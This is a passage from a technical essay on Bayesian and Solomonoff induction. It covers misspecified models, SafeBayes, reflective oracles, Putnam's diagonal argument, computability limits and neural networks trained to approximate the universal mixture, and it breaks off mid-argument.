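*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists other problems that can arise without realizability. Probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may be bad. The coins show the first two. When the mixture gives heads a probability of 2/3, heads still comes up half the time, and the mixture's estimate of the coin's bias is usually wrong by about 1/6.

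Leaving the truth off the list of hypotheses also slows learning when one listed hypothesis is better than the other. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider two coins with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If the real probability is 0.6, the posterior eventually settles on the 0.8 coin, but after 50 tosses there is still about a one-in-ten chance that it does not yet favour that coin. If the real probability is 0.8, this almost never happens. They also cite Yang's conjecture that unwarranted confidence of the kind seen with the fair coin explains why Bayesian methods are often overconfident about evolutionary trees.

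With coins, this is easily fixed by including every probability between the two extremes. In general, though, learning as fast as with a true model requires the list to contain every mixture of its members, not just hypotheses that fill the gaps between them. For ordinary regression, as Grünwald and van Ommen note, this would mean allowing noise distributions made of any number of overlapping bell curves, which is impractical.

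### A regression with the wrong noise

Linear regression models a number as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen generated each outcome as 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus noise. The Bayesian learner averaged over models that used no inputs, the first input, the first two, and so on up to the first 50. In every model, the noise has the same variance at every data point.

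This assumption was true in one version of the experiment. In the other, about half of the data points, chosen by coin toss, had zero for every input and for the outcome. The rest had noise with twice the original variance, so the average noise variance was the same in both versions. The four-input model with the correct weights remained the best available for both log loss and squared error. The points at zero lie exactly where this model predicts, so one would expect them to be harmless.

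Bayesian averaging worked very well when the noise assumption was true. When it was false, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs, and for about the first 100 data points the average squared error was about three times that of the best model. The learner eventually recovered, but it took longer with 100 available inputs than with 50. The researchers infer that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs. They have not proved this for regression, although Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved such a failure for a more artificial classification task.

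The log loss was excellent throughout. An average over many complicated models can have a very narrow spread at zero, where half the data lie, and a wider spread elsewhere. No single model on the list could do this, because each has only one noise level. The mixture's low log loss at zero more than made up for its poor predictions at other points. After about 90 data points, it led the best single model by so much that, had the assumptions been true, the probability of such a lead would have been below $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion.

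The regret theorem's bound therefore held by a wide margin even though the predictions people would care about were bad. A near-optimal log loss implies a near-optimal squared error for a single linear model, but not for a mixture of such models. This is a serious weakness in any foundation that relies on log loss alone, because most users of a regression want to know how far off its predictions will be.

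### Updating more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the weights respond less to the data. After the string $x$, hypothesis $i$ gets a weight proportional to

$$w_i\,\mu_i(x)^{\eta},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. A rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 means that the weights never change.

With the two coins and a rate of 0.01, the log-odds move by 0.01 per toss. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the prediction is typically within about 0.06 of one half. But if the 2/3 coin is the real one, reaching odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favor takes about 3,000 tosses on average instead of 30. So slow updating helps only when the hypotheses are wrong, and the predictor doesn't know in advance whether they are.

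Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses the rate from the data. In the main experiments, it tried 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it went through the data in order and scored the predictions that would result from drawing one hypothesis at random according to the current weights. It then picked the rate with the lowest total log loss. Scoring random draws removes the advantage of averaging, so a rate scores well only if most of the weight is on hypotheses that predict well by themselves. The more obvious approach, choosing the rate at which the mixture gives the data the highest probability, tends to select a rate close to 1 and does not help.

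SafeBayes did slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. When the data included the points at zero, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points to reach a given squared error, which is as few as one can reasonably expect because half of them contain almost no information. Standard ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, had severe problems on the same data.

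These experiments show that slower updating can work, but not how often it is needed. The paper calls its data "evilly chosen" and leaves open whether real data cause the same failure. Ordinary Bayesian averaging also did well with one other standard prior until the share of points at zero was increased. An earlier convergence proof for SafeBayes assumes a limit on the ratio of the probabilities that any two hypotheses give an outcome, and linear regression has no such limit. The 2017 journal version also shows that the standard theorems on Bayesian learning with false models do not cover this regression either.

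The method also looks for good individual hypotheses, which is not always what one needs. With the 1/3 and 2/3 coins, a randomly drawn coin has an average log loss of 1.085 bits per toss whatever the weights, so the score gives no reason to prefer the slow learning rate that would keep the prediction near one half. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes for someone who cares only about log loss. The right learning rate therefore depends on what the predictions are for, as well as on how wrong the models are.

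### How far a mixture can fall behind

The coins and the regression models are particular lists. Daniil Ryabko has studied what mixtures can do for any set of hypotheses, including sets too large to list. When the true source is in the set, mixtures are close to unbeatable. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, proves that for every set of measures $C$ and every predictor $\rho$ of any kind, there is a mixture $\nu$ of countably many members of $C$ such that

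$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,\nu) \le D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho) + 8\log_2 n + O(\log\log n)$$

for every source $\mu$ in $C$. Over a million symbols, this allows the mixture about 160 bits of extra loss plus smaller terms. The theorem does not provide a way to find the mixture.

When the source can be anything, a mixture may be much worse than some other predictor. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) starts with a coin that produces a 1 with probability 1/3, and defines one hypothesis for each sequence typical of that coin. Each hypothesis predicts exactly as the coin would while the data match its sequence, and after any mismatch it predicts the symbol 2 forever.

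If the data are one of these sequences, the coin's own probabilities and the hypothesis built on the right sequence both give a loss of about 0.918 bits per symbol. But a Bayesian has to spread the starting weights over all the sequences. After $n$ symbols, the hypotheses that still agree with the data typically had a total starting weight of only about $2^{-0.918n}$. This adds another 0.918 bits per symbol, for a total loss of about 1.84, which is worse than the 1.58 from guessing evenly among the three symbols.

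The coin's randomness counts against the Bayesian twice, once in the probability that each hypothesis gives its own sequence and again in the weight needed to single out that hypothesis. It counts against Manfred's error list only once, because a corrected program gives its own output a probability of 1. Ryabko thinks the problem also affects non-Bayesian ways of combining the hypotheses. The good predictor in this example is based on the coin itself, and is neither in the set of hypotheses nor a mixture of them.

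Solomonoff induction avoids this result because its list is countable, so each hypothesis can have a fixed positive weight and the regret theorem applies. But this helps only when the record is long enough. For a record of fixed length, a finite list with one such hypothesis per typical sequence produces the same doubled loss.

Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a set large enough to include the true source, even if no predictor can then do well on every source in it. Where this is not possible, he requires only that some member of the set predict the data with an average error that shrinks to zero, even if the source is outside the set. There is then a mixture, chosen without knowing the source, whose average error also shrinks to zero. For example, a well-known mixture over all processes that depend on a limited number of past symbols also learns to predict every stationary process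 (one whose statistics do not change over time), even if that process depends on its entire past.

This condition is close to what Manfred asked for, since it replaces a true model with one that is good enough. However, the theorem applies only in the long run and gives no bound on the error after a given number of symbols. It also requires some model's error to shrink to zero, so a stock-price model that always leaves out the same influence on prices doesn't qualify, however useful it is.

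### A predictor inside its own world

Ryabko's advice to include the true source may be impossible to follow for a predictor that belongs to the world it predicts. A complete model of that world would contain a complete model of the predictor, which would take up as much room as the predictor has. In the words of Demski and Garrabrant, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." (An agent, in this literature, is something that chooses actions as well as making predictions.)

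This argument applies to working out every detail of the world, not to writing down a description of it. A program can contain its own source code, and a short description of physics can cover a very large universe. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true laws and starting conditions of its world but work out their consequences only roughly. The agent's list of hypotheses would then include the true one, but the agent could not apply Bayes' rule because it would not know what probability that hypothesis gives to the data.

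Another difficulty arises when predictions influence what they predict. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and then build the road to make it wrong. No map of that road can be accurate, however much room or time the mapmaker has. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors if both players want to win and each can predict the other better than chance. In such cases, assuming realizability can lead to a contradiction, whereas in ordinary statistics the assumption may just be unrealistic.

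Solomonoff induction has this problem when an agent uses it to predict itself. Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that predicts its environment with a universal mixture and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments in its mixture, so the mixture does not include the process that produces AIXI's own actions.

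To see how much this matters, they treat actions and observations as a single sequence and let the universal mixture predict it. In their simplest environment, each observation copies the action before it. Yet for some sequence of actions, the probability the mixture gives to the correct copy repeatedly falls below some fixed level less than 1. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, as Solomonoff preferred, the mixture learns to predict the observations in this environment and in any other deterministic computable one. In both results, an adversary can choose the actions. Nobody knows whether an agent using the mixture would ever choose the harmful sequence on its own.

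### Oracles that answer at random

Game theorists call realizability the "grain of truth" condition. Players meet it if their beliefs give some positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that, in a repeated game, players who meet this condition and choose their best responses end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

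*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Some strategies cooperate until a given round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, its best response is also one of them. This stops being true if we add the strategy of copying the other player's last move. A Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the players it is predicting, and players that predict each other cannot all meet this requirement.

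Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that takes a program and a number $p$ and reports whether the program prints 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program may itself call the oracle. This seems to allow a contradiction, because a program could use the oracle to check whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0 and then do the opposite.

The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering such a question at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This is allowed because the oracle has to be right only when the true probability is above or below $p$, and it may give any answer when the two are equal. It may also give any answer in some cases where a program might never print anything. Programs can therefore use the oracle to predict other programs that are predicting them, without an endless loop.

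Leike and his colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so an ordinary program can approximate its answers with guesses that eventually settle, although there is no general way to tell when they have. Their set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied a solution. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over the new set of strategies come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. If the game is unknown, a Bayesian player may avoid risky actions and so never learn enough. Players can still approach equilibrium by Thompson sampling, in which they draw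 a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. All the strategies involved are limit-computable.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same device to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. With reflective oracles, the set of hypotheses can cover all computable universes and still contain the one these agents live in. The predictions then converge to the truth, even while other agents are learning.

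An agent's own behaviour also becomes evidence about others. A universe whose agents run similar programs has a shorter description than one whose agents have nothing in common, so it gets more weight. An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can conclude that the copy will make the same choice it does, and can therefore choose to cooperate. A standard agent, which treats its own choice as separate from the world, would defect.

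This work shows that predictors can include themselves and one another among their hypotheses without contradiction. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power, and Wyeth and Hutter call this the approach's main limitation, and a serious one. The fact that its guesses would eventually settle is little help to a predictor with an hour of computing time.

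A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's work, doubted that any theory of this type could guide limited predictors. Solomonoff induction compares all computable methods and follows the successful ones, but any method people can run is just one of those being compared. A strong chess player's moves may resemble the result of consulting every chess player and weighting their advice by past success, but the player does nothing like that. Another commenter answered that exhaustive search is also impossible in chess, and that searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning still works well. The first commenter replied that the same ideal can be approximated in many ways, and that being an approximation does not explain why one of them works. For example, many infinite series add up to π, but how close the first few terms come depends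 on the series.

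## Why no computable predictor keeps the guarantee

The universal mixture learns every computable pattern, but no program can compute its predictions. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. A predictor is computable if a program can work out its probabilities to any desired accuracy in a finite time. Putnam's paper, *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic*, attacked Rudolf Carnap's project of defining a numerical degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis.

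### A sequence that does the opposite

Take any computable predictor $p$ and build a sequence one symbol at a time. Run the predictor on the symbols so far. Its two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one symbol has a probability of one half or less. Write that symbol next, and in a tie write 0:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(1\,|\,x_1\dots x_t) < \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

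A program can follow these instructions, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. Logicians call this construction a diagonal argument, and the sequence it produces is the predictor's diagonal sequence.

Laplace's rule of succession, with its probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ for a 1 after $s$ ones in $n$ symbols, makes a simple test case.

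| Step | Ones so far | Probability of a 1 | Symbol written | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The diagonal sequence is 010101..., a very simple pattern. Over the first thousand symbols, Laplace's rule loses about 1,005 bits. A program that prints "01" over and over loses none, and a predictor that always assigns each symbol probability one half loses 1,000.

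Adding the missing pattern to the predictor doesn't solve the problem, because the new predictor has a diagonal sequence of its own. Suppose the new predictor gives half its starting weight to Laplace's rule and half to the alternating sequence. At the first step it assigns probability 1/4 to a 1, so its diagonal sequence starts with a 1. That 1 rules out the alternating sequence, so the construction continues against Laplace's rule alone and produces 10010101... Adding this sequence as well would produce a predictor with yet another diagonal sequence.

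A program for the diagonal sequence needs only the predictor's own code and a few lines that do the opposite. The universal mixture's total loss on the sequence is therefore at most about the length of the predictor's program, so against a one-megabyte predictor the argument guarantees that the mixture will pull ahead only after about eight million symbols. (If a program can only approximate the probabilities, it may be unable to recognize an exact tie. It can still find a symbol with a probability below 0.501, which costs the predictor at least 0.997 bits.)

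Carnap's answer was to consider only "laws of finite span", in which a symbol's probability depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). Putnam's own example was a law that puts red at every prime-numbered position, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Carnap's restriction does answer the diagonal argument, because a computable mixture can learn every law of finite span, including the alternating one, and its diagonal sequence obeys no such law. But Putnam's complaint was that scientists could discover the prime-number law with existing methods, so an adequate theory of those methods should allow its discovery too.

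Putnam thought that another method escaped his proof. It checks hypotheses in the order people proposed them and predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that the method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can generate a list of exactly the computable sequences, and a Bayesian mixture with access to the same supply would learn just as well. The limit therefore applies to all computable methods, whether or not they use probabilities.

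### Levin's escape and why it fails

Levin's semimeasures seem to avoid the problem, and the reason is easier to see with ordinary functions. Suppose a program could compute $f(i,x)$, the value at $x$ of the $i$-th function on a list of all computable functions that always give an answer. Then $g(x) = f(x,x)+1$ would also be computable and always give an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list, which is a contradiction. If the list also includes functions that run forever on some inputs, $f(i,i)$ may be undefined, so adding 1 to it no longer leads to a contradiction. Similarly, once programs are allowed to stop producing output, the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures can include a member that dominates all the others.

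But a forecaster needs the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and the ratio of two rising numbers can move in either direction. Suppose a search has found programs that continue the data with a 1, with a total weight of 0.06, and programs that continue them with a 0, with a total weight of 0.04. The estimated probability of a 1 is 0.6. If the search then finds another 0.06 of weight for a 0, the estimate drops to 0.375. Another 0.08 for a 1 raises it to 0.58. The estimates eventually settle, but there is no general way to tell when they have, so the predictions are only limit-computable.

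*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how far each version of the universal mixture is from being computable.

| Version | Probability of a whole string | Prediction of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | lower semicomputable | limit-computable |
| $M$ rescaled so that predictions add up to 1 | limit-computable | limit-computable |
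| $M$ without programs that stop printing | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |

The limit-computable entries are exact in that no program can approximate those values steadily from below or from above. The results in the last row hold for some universal machines, and they show that removing the silent programs makes the values harder to compute. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must at least be limit-computable, because no ordinary computer can even approach anything harder.

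Sterkenburg has a short proof that the predictions of $M$ cannot be lower semicomputable. If they were, a program could eventually confirm any case in which the probability of a 1 is above one half. It could then build a sequence by finding a run of 1s after which another 1 has probability above one half, adding a 0 after that run, and repeating these steps. It would always find such a run, because the mixture learns to predict 1s if they continue long enough. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the mixture would lose more than one bit on each of infinitely many 0s. This contradicts the regret theorem, which makes its total loss on any computable sequence finite. Leike and Hutter had already proved the result with a sequence in which every second symbol copies the one before it.

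This undermines the defence Sterkenburg suggested in 2016, that the universal mixture predicts about as well as any method we could devise. If a predictor can count as a method by being limit-computable, then every other limit-computable predictor counts too. Each has a limit-computable diagonal sequence that it never learns, so none is the best. Sterkenburg shows that the same is true at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of incomputable problems.

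Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that an imaginary device for answering incomputable questions does not help either if its answers are deterministic. Reflective oracles, which may answer at random in a tie, do help. With such an oracle, some class of measures contains its own best predictor, and a program that consults the oracle can compute that predictor's forecasts. Suppose someone uses the oracle to generate a diagonal sequence, which does the opposite of each forecast. The predictor then loses more than one bit on every forecast other than one half, and dominance limits the expected number of times this can happen. From some point on, every forecast is exactly one half and the diagonal sequence is random. However, Putnam's argument implies that no program can compute the oracle itself.

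### Predicting before the estimates settle

Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable prediction to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any time and will give a preliminary answer. Someone predicting tomorrow's share prices has to stop the algorithm before tomorrow and use the preliminary answer it has by then.

Sterkenburg asks how such a forecaster decides when to stop. One possible rule is to run the first $n$ programs for $n^2$ steps each before predicting the next symbol. The approximation and this rule together form a computable predictor, which has its own diagonal sequence. A rule that no program can follow would avoid this, but then it's hard to see in what sense the forecaster could make the prediction.

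The program that prints the diagonal sequence is on the list of programs to run. It doesn't influence the prediction because it must carry out the whole approximation before printing the next symbol, which takes longer than the time limit allows. A longer limit would let this program finish, but it would also create a new predictor whose diagonal sequence takes even longer to compute.

### Neth's dilemma

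Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the charge of incomputability by pointing to computable approximations. When critics say that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, the usual answer is that all universal mixtures eventually converge. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that nobody can give both answers at once:

1. If eventual agreement is the reason not to worry about the choice of machine, then the predictors that people actually use must eventually agree.
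2. People can use only computable predictors, so they have to use computable approximations.
3. By Putnam's argument, every such approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, because the first $n$ symbols of its diagonal sequence have a probability of at most $2^{-n}$.
4. Two approximations can have different diagonal sequences, and one can give a positive probability to a sequence to which the other gives zero.
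5. The theorem that guarantees eventual agreement, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, does not apply in that case.

Two approximations may therefore disagree forever, whether they come from different universal machines or are different ways of approximating the same mixture.

Laplace's rule and its repaired version already behave like this. After 010101, the repaired predictor gives a probability of 0.996 that the next bit is 0, and Laplace's rule gives one half. Their predictions will not converge however long the alternation continues. The repaired predictor becomes almost certain that it will last forever, while Laplace's rule always gives that outcome probability zero. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that generalizes this. If one predictor gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability zero, it must also give positive probability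 to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence. Before any data arrives, the repaired predictor gives this growing disagreement a probability of one half.

Neth considers accepting only approximations that rule out the same computable patterns. This would restore agreement, but everyone would then be assuming in advance that those patterns don't occur, and Solomonoff induction was meant to make such assumptions unnecessary. A reasoner could also claim to hold the universal mixture's probabilities as its beliefs and use approximations only to report them. Neth doubts that a physical reasoner can hold beliefs that no computation could represent or act on.

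The dilemma seems sound as an argument against a guarantee, but permanent disagreement need not be common. If two approximations both give some weight to the true source, both converge to it and so to each other. Two people with rival approximations can also average them, and neither original will then beat the average by more than one bit. But they can't guarantee in advance that they will agree for every computable source. Neth points out that subjective Bayesians, who regard starting weights as personal assumptions about the world, never expected such a guarantee.

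### An ideal to approximate?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his method could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this view with ideal epistemology, the study of standards of rationality that no real person could meet. Nobody has perfectly consistent beliefs, but it may still be worth making them more consistent. Similarly, time-limited approximations get closer to the universal mixture as the time limit grows.

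Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, makes a more practical case. He gives his own version of the diagonal argument and concludes that incomputability is a desirable feature, because any method that can find every pattern must have it. He concedes that we can never know how close an approximation is to the ideal, but he thinks forecasters rarely need to know this. What they need is an estimate of their future errors, which they can get by testing a model on data they did not use to fit it. They also need to search for good models and compare them. For comparison, Solomonoff scores each model by

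$$|R| - \log_2 S,$$

where $|R|$ is the length of its program and $S$ is the probability it gave to the data. Lower scores are better. Suppose that the program for Laplace's rule takes 60 bits and the one for the alternating sequence takes 40. After a thousand alternating symbols, their scores are about 1,065 and 40. Each extra bit halves a model's weight, so Laplace's rule has almost no influence left. A forecaster with limited time should look for the set of models with the greatest total weight.

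This is sensible advice, but greater total weight doesn't always mean a better prediction. In the earlier example, the total rose from 0.10 to 0.16 and then to 0.24, while the estimated probability of a 1 fell from 0.6 to 0.375 and then rose to 0.58. If the universal mixture's prediction is 0.58, the search made the forecast much worse before improving it. Testing on fresh data would expose a predictor that loses a bit on every symbol. But these tests work equally well for predictors unrelated to Solomonoff induction, so they do little to show that the ideal is useful.

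Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, even a foolish one that expects every run to end at the next symbol. One can build a universal machine that simulates this predictor when its input starts with a 0, and works normally only after reading a million 1s at the start. If the cut-off used to approximate this machine's mixture never reaches the inputs that start with a million 1s, the result is exactly the foolish predictor.

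Sterkenburg also doubts that the ideal can guide research. The theory gives no reason to prefer one universal mixture over another, so researchers can't use it to choose which one to approximate. Every computable approximation also loses the ability that made the ideal attractive, which was learning all computable patterns. The remaining advice is roughly to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He would rather researchers examine the assumptions behind their methods.

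A defender can answer that approximation is a property of a series of predictors, run on one machine chosen beforehand with longer and longer time limits. For any fixed data, the predictions of such a series approach the universal mixture's prediction, while the foolish predictor repeated forever generally does not. Sterkenburg accepts that there is a clear sense in which larger limits give better approximations. He uses the rigged machine mainly against the claim that machine learning has been moving towards Solomonoff induction, and he grants that after-the-fact reconstructions of this kind are the wrong way to decide how to predict. The defender's answer therefore shows that the ideal has some content, but it is about where the series ends up, and a forecaster has to use one of its early members.

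One could also require an ordinary machine, such as a standard programming language. This excludes the rigged machine, but if we choose ordinary languages because they give short programs to the patterns we expect to meet, we are making an assumption about the world. Solomonoff came to welcome such assumptions, so he could defend the requirement this way, though anyone who wants the theory to work without them could not.

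A more promising reply is that a computable approximation has a guarantee of its own. Suppose a forecaster has time to run a thousand predictors and gives them equal weights. By the same dominance argument as for the universal mixture, the forecaster's total loss on any data is at most about 10 bits more than that of the best of the thousand. Putnam's argument does not refute this guarantee. The mixture loses at least $n$ bits on the first $n$ symbols of its diagonal sequence, so each of the thousand predictors must lose at least about $n - 10$. However, the guarantee does not cover programs that the forecaster had no time to run, and one of those may predict the sequence perfectly.

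## How much is lost when the ideal mixture is only approximated

A forecaster can train a single predictor to imitate the whole ideal mixture instead of averaging a limited number of predictors, but the imitation will be slightly off. Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that this inaccuracy adds almost nothing to the total error when averaged over all the sources in the mixture, but can make the total error hundreds of times larger on a single rare source.

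### Learning a mixture from examples

A predictor can learn to imitate a mixture without applying Bayes' rule. The earlier mixture contained a fair coin (weight 1/2), "always 1" (1/4) and the alternating sequence 1010... (1/4). Suppose we generate millions of training sequences, choosing the source of each according to these weights. Among the sequences that begin with 1, 1, 1, one fifth come from the coin and four fifths from "always 1", so the next symbol is a 1 in 90% of them. The mixture gives a 1 the same probability. A neural network that learns to match these frequencies will therefore predict as the mixture does, without being given a description of the sources.

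This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, because training prepares the network to work out a new source from the symbols it sees. The average log loss of a predictor $\rho$ on training sequences of length $n$ is

$$\mathbf{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2\rho(x)\big] = H_n(\xi) + D_n(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The first term is the mixture's own average loss, which no predictor can get below. The second is the KL divergence between the mixture and the predictor, which training can reduce. If it is at most $\eta$, the predictor's average loss over a whole sequence is at most $\eta$ bits more than the mixture's. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) calls the result amortized Bayesian prediction. Training does the heavy computation once, and each later prediction takes a single pass through a network with fixed parameters.

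The method suits Solomonoff induction because drawing samples from the universal mixture is much easier than computing its probabilities. Sampling requires only a universal machine fed with coin tosses, plus a time limit for programs that stop printing.

### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this with a universal programming language of seven instructions. They ran each random program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output from an alphabet of 17. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes each. These included transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. Each network was trained on 128 sequences at each of 500,000 steps, or 64 million in total.

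Since nobody can compute the universal mixture, the researchers first tested the method on a mixture they could compute. In a variable-order Markov source, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of those bits matter depends on their values. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture over such sources. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer matched the algorithm's average regret, and the largest LSTM came close.

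For the random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit on the universal mixture's loss. They took the program behind each test sequence, deleted instructions that had no effect, and counted $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits, for each one left. A program with 20 remaining instructions gives a limit of 56 bits. All the networks had an average loss below the limit, even though they never saw the programs. But the universal mixture adds up the weights of every program that prints the same output, so its loss may be much lower than the limit, which the researchers describe as loose. The result shows that the networks learned a good deal about the data, but not how close they came to the mixture.

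Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. But on test sequences of 1,024 symbols, longer than those they trained on, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after the 256th symbol, and their errors were often about ten times those of the other networks. LSTMs did best. Context tree weighting, an exact mixture, works equally well at any length, so a network can match it at the training length without having learned a rule that works on longer sequences.

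Another problem is that only about one in 5,000 random programs printed anything other than a regular pattern. The researchers raised this share to 2.5% by making each instruction's probability depend on the previous two, and proved that the resulting mixture is still universal. They had not yet retrained the networks on the improved data when they published.

The review by Genewein and colleagues reports the gap in another case where the exact answer is known, that of coins whose bias changes at unknown times. Over 256 tosses, the trained networks' total loss differed from the exact Bayesian algorithm's by about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. An $\eta$ of about 0.01 is therefore realistic, at least for a simple mixture.

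### One source and the average source

Suppose that $\eta$ limits the divergence from the mixture however long the sequence gets, and that the true source $\mu$ has weight $w$. Write $S(\mu,\rho)$ for the expected sum of the predictor's squared errors. For the exact mixture this is at most $\ln 2\cdot\log_2(1/w)$. For the approximation, Li and Teng prove that

$$S(\mu,\rho) \le \frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

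The factor in front is about 1.10. With $w = 2^{-20}$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is about 11,500, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture.

The $\eta/w$ arises because dominance guarantees a history no more than $w$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. An error after a history that $\mu$ is certain to produce may therefore count towards $\eta$ with a weight of only $w$. Turning this around, an average squared distance of $\ln 2\cdot\eta$ between the predictor and the mixture can become $\ln 2\cdot\eta/w$ when $\mu$ generates the data. The mixture's own distance from $\mu$ comes on top of this. Combining the two distances with the triangle inequality gives

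$$S(\mu,\rho) \le \ln 2\left(\sqrt{\log_2\frac{1}{w}} + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{w}}\right)^2,$$

which follows from another of Li and Teng's theorems and lowers the limit in the example to about 7,900. The table uses this version with $\eta = 0.01$.

| Weight of the source | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-5}$ | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| $2^{-10}$ | 6.9 | 28 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 13.9 | 7,900 |
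| $2^{-30}$ | 20.8 | 7.5 million |

The picture is very different if we average over the sources, counting each in proportion to its weight. The approximation then adds at most $\ln 2\cdot\eta$ to the expected error, which is less than 0.007 in the example. After any history, the mixture's prediction is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by how probable each source now is. The mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any point equals their mean squared distance to their own average, plus the squared distance from that average to the point. Adding this up over all histories gives an exact equation:

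$$\mathbf{E}_{\mu\sim w}\,S_n(\mu,\rho) = \mathbf{E}_{\mu\sim w}\,S_n(\mu,\xi) + S_n(\xi,\rho).$$

The last term is the whole cost of approximating, and it is at most $\ln 2\cdot\eta$.

The two results are compatible because a source with weight $2^{-20}$ and 5,000 units of extra error adds only 0.005 to the average. The equation also implies that, with $\eta = 0.01$, the sources on which the expected total squared distance between the predictor's and the mixture's predictions is 1 or more have a combined weight below 0.7%.

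The average result also holds for log loss, but not for the squared Hellinger distance. Suppose the only sources are "always 1" with weight 3/4 and "always 0" with weight 1/4. At the first step, the mixture assigns probability 0.75 to a 1, but a probability of 0.9 would minimize the average Hellinger error. A predictor that assigns 0.74 instead has a divergence of only 0.0004 bits from the mixture, yet its average Hellinger error is 0.0037 higher than the mixture's, a difference about ten times as large as the divergence. As the predictor gets closer to the mixture, the extra error shrinks only as the square root of $\eta$.

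### Spoiling the predictions after a rare beginning

Li and Teng construct a predictor to show that the $\eta/w$ term is unavoidable. Consider a source that prints some arbitrary-looking bits and then zeros forever, and let $q$ be the probability that the mixture gives to these opening bits. The predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it gives each symbol a probability of one half for the next $N$ steps, as long as the zeros continue.

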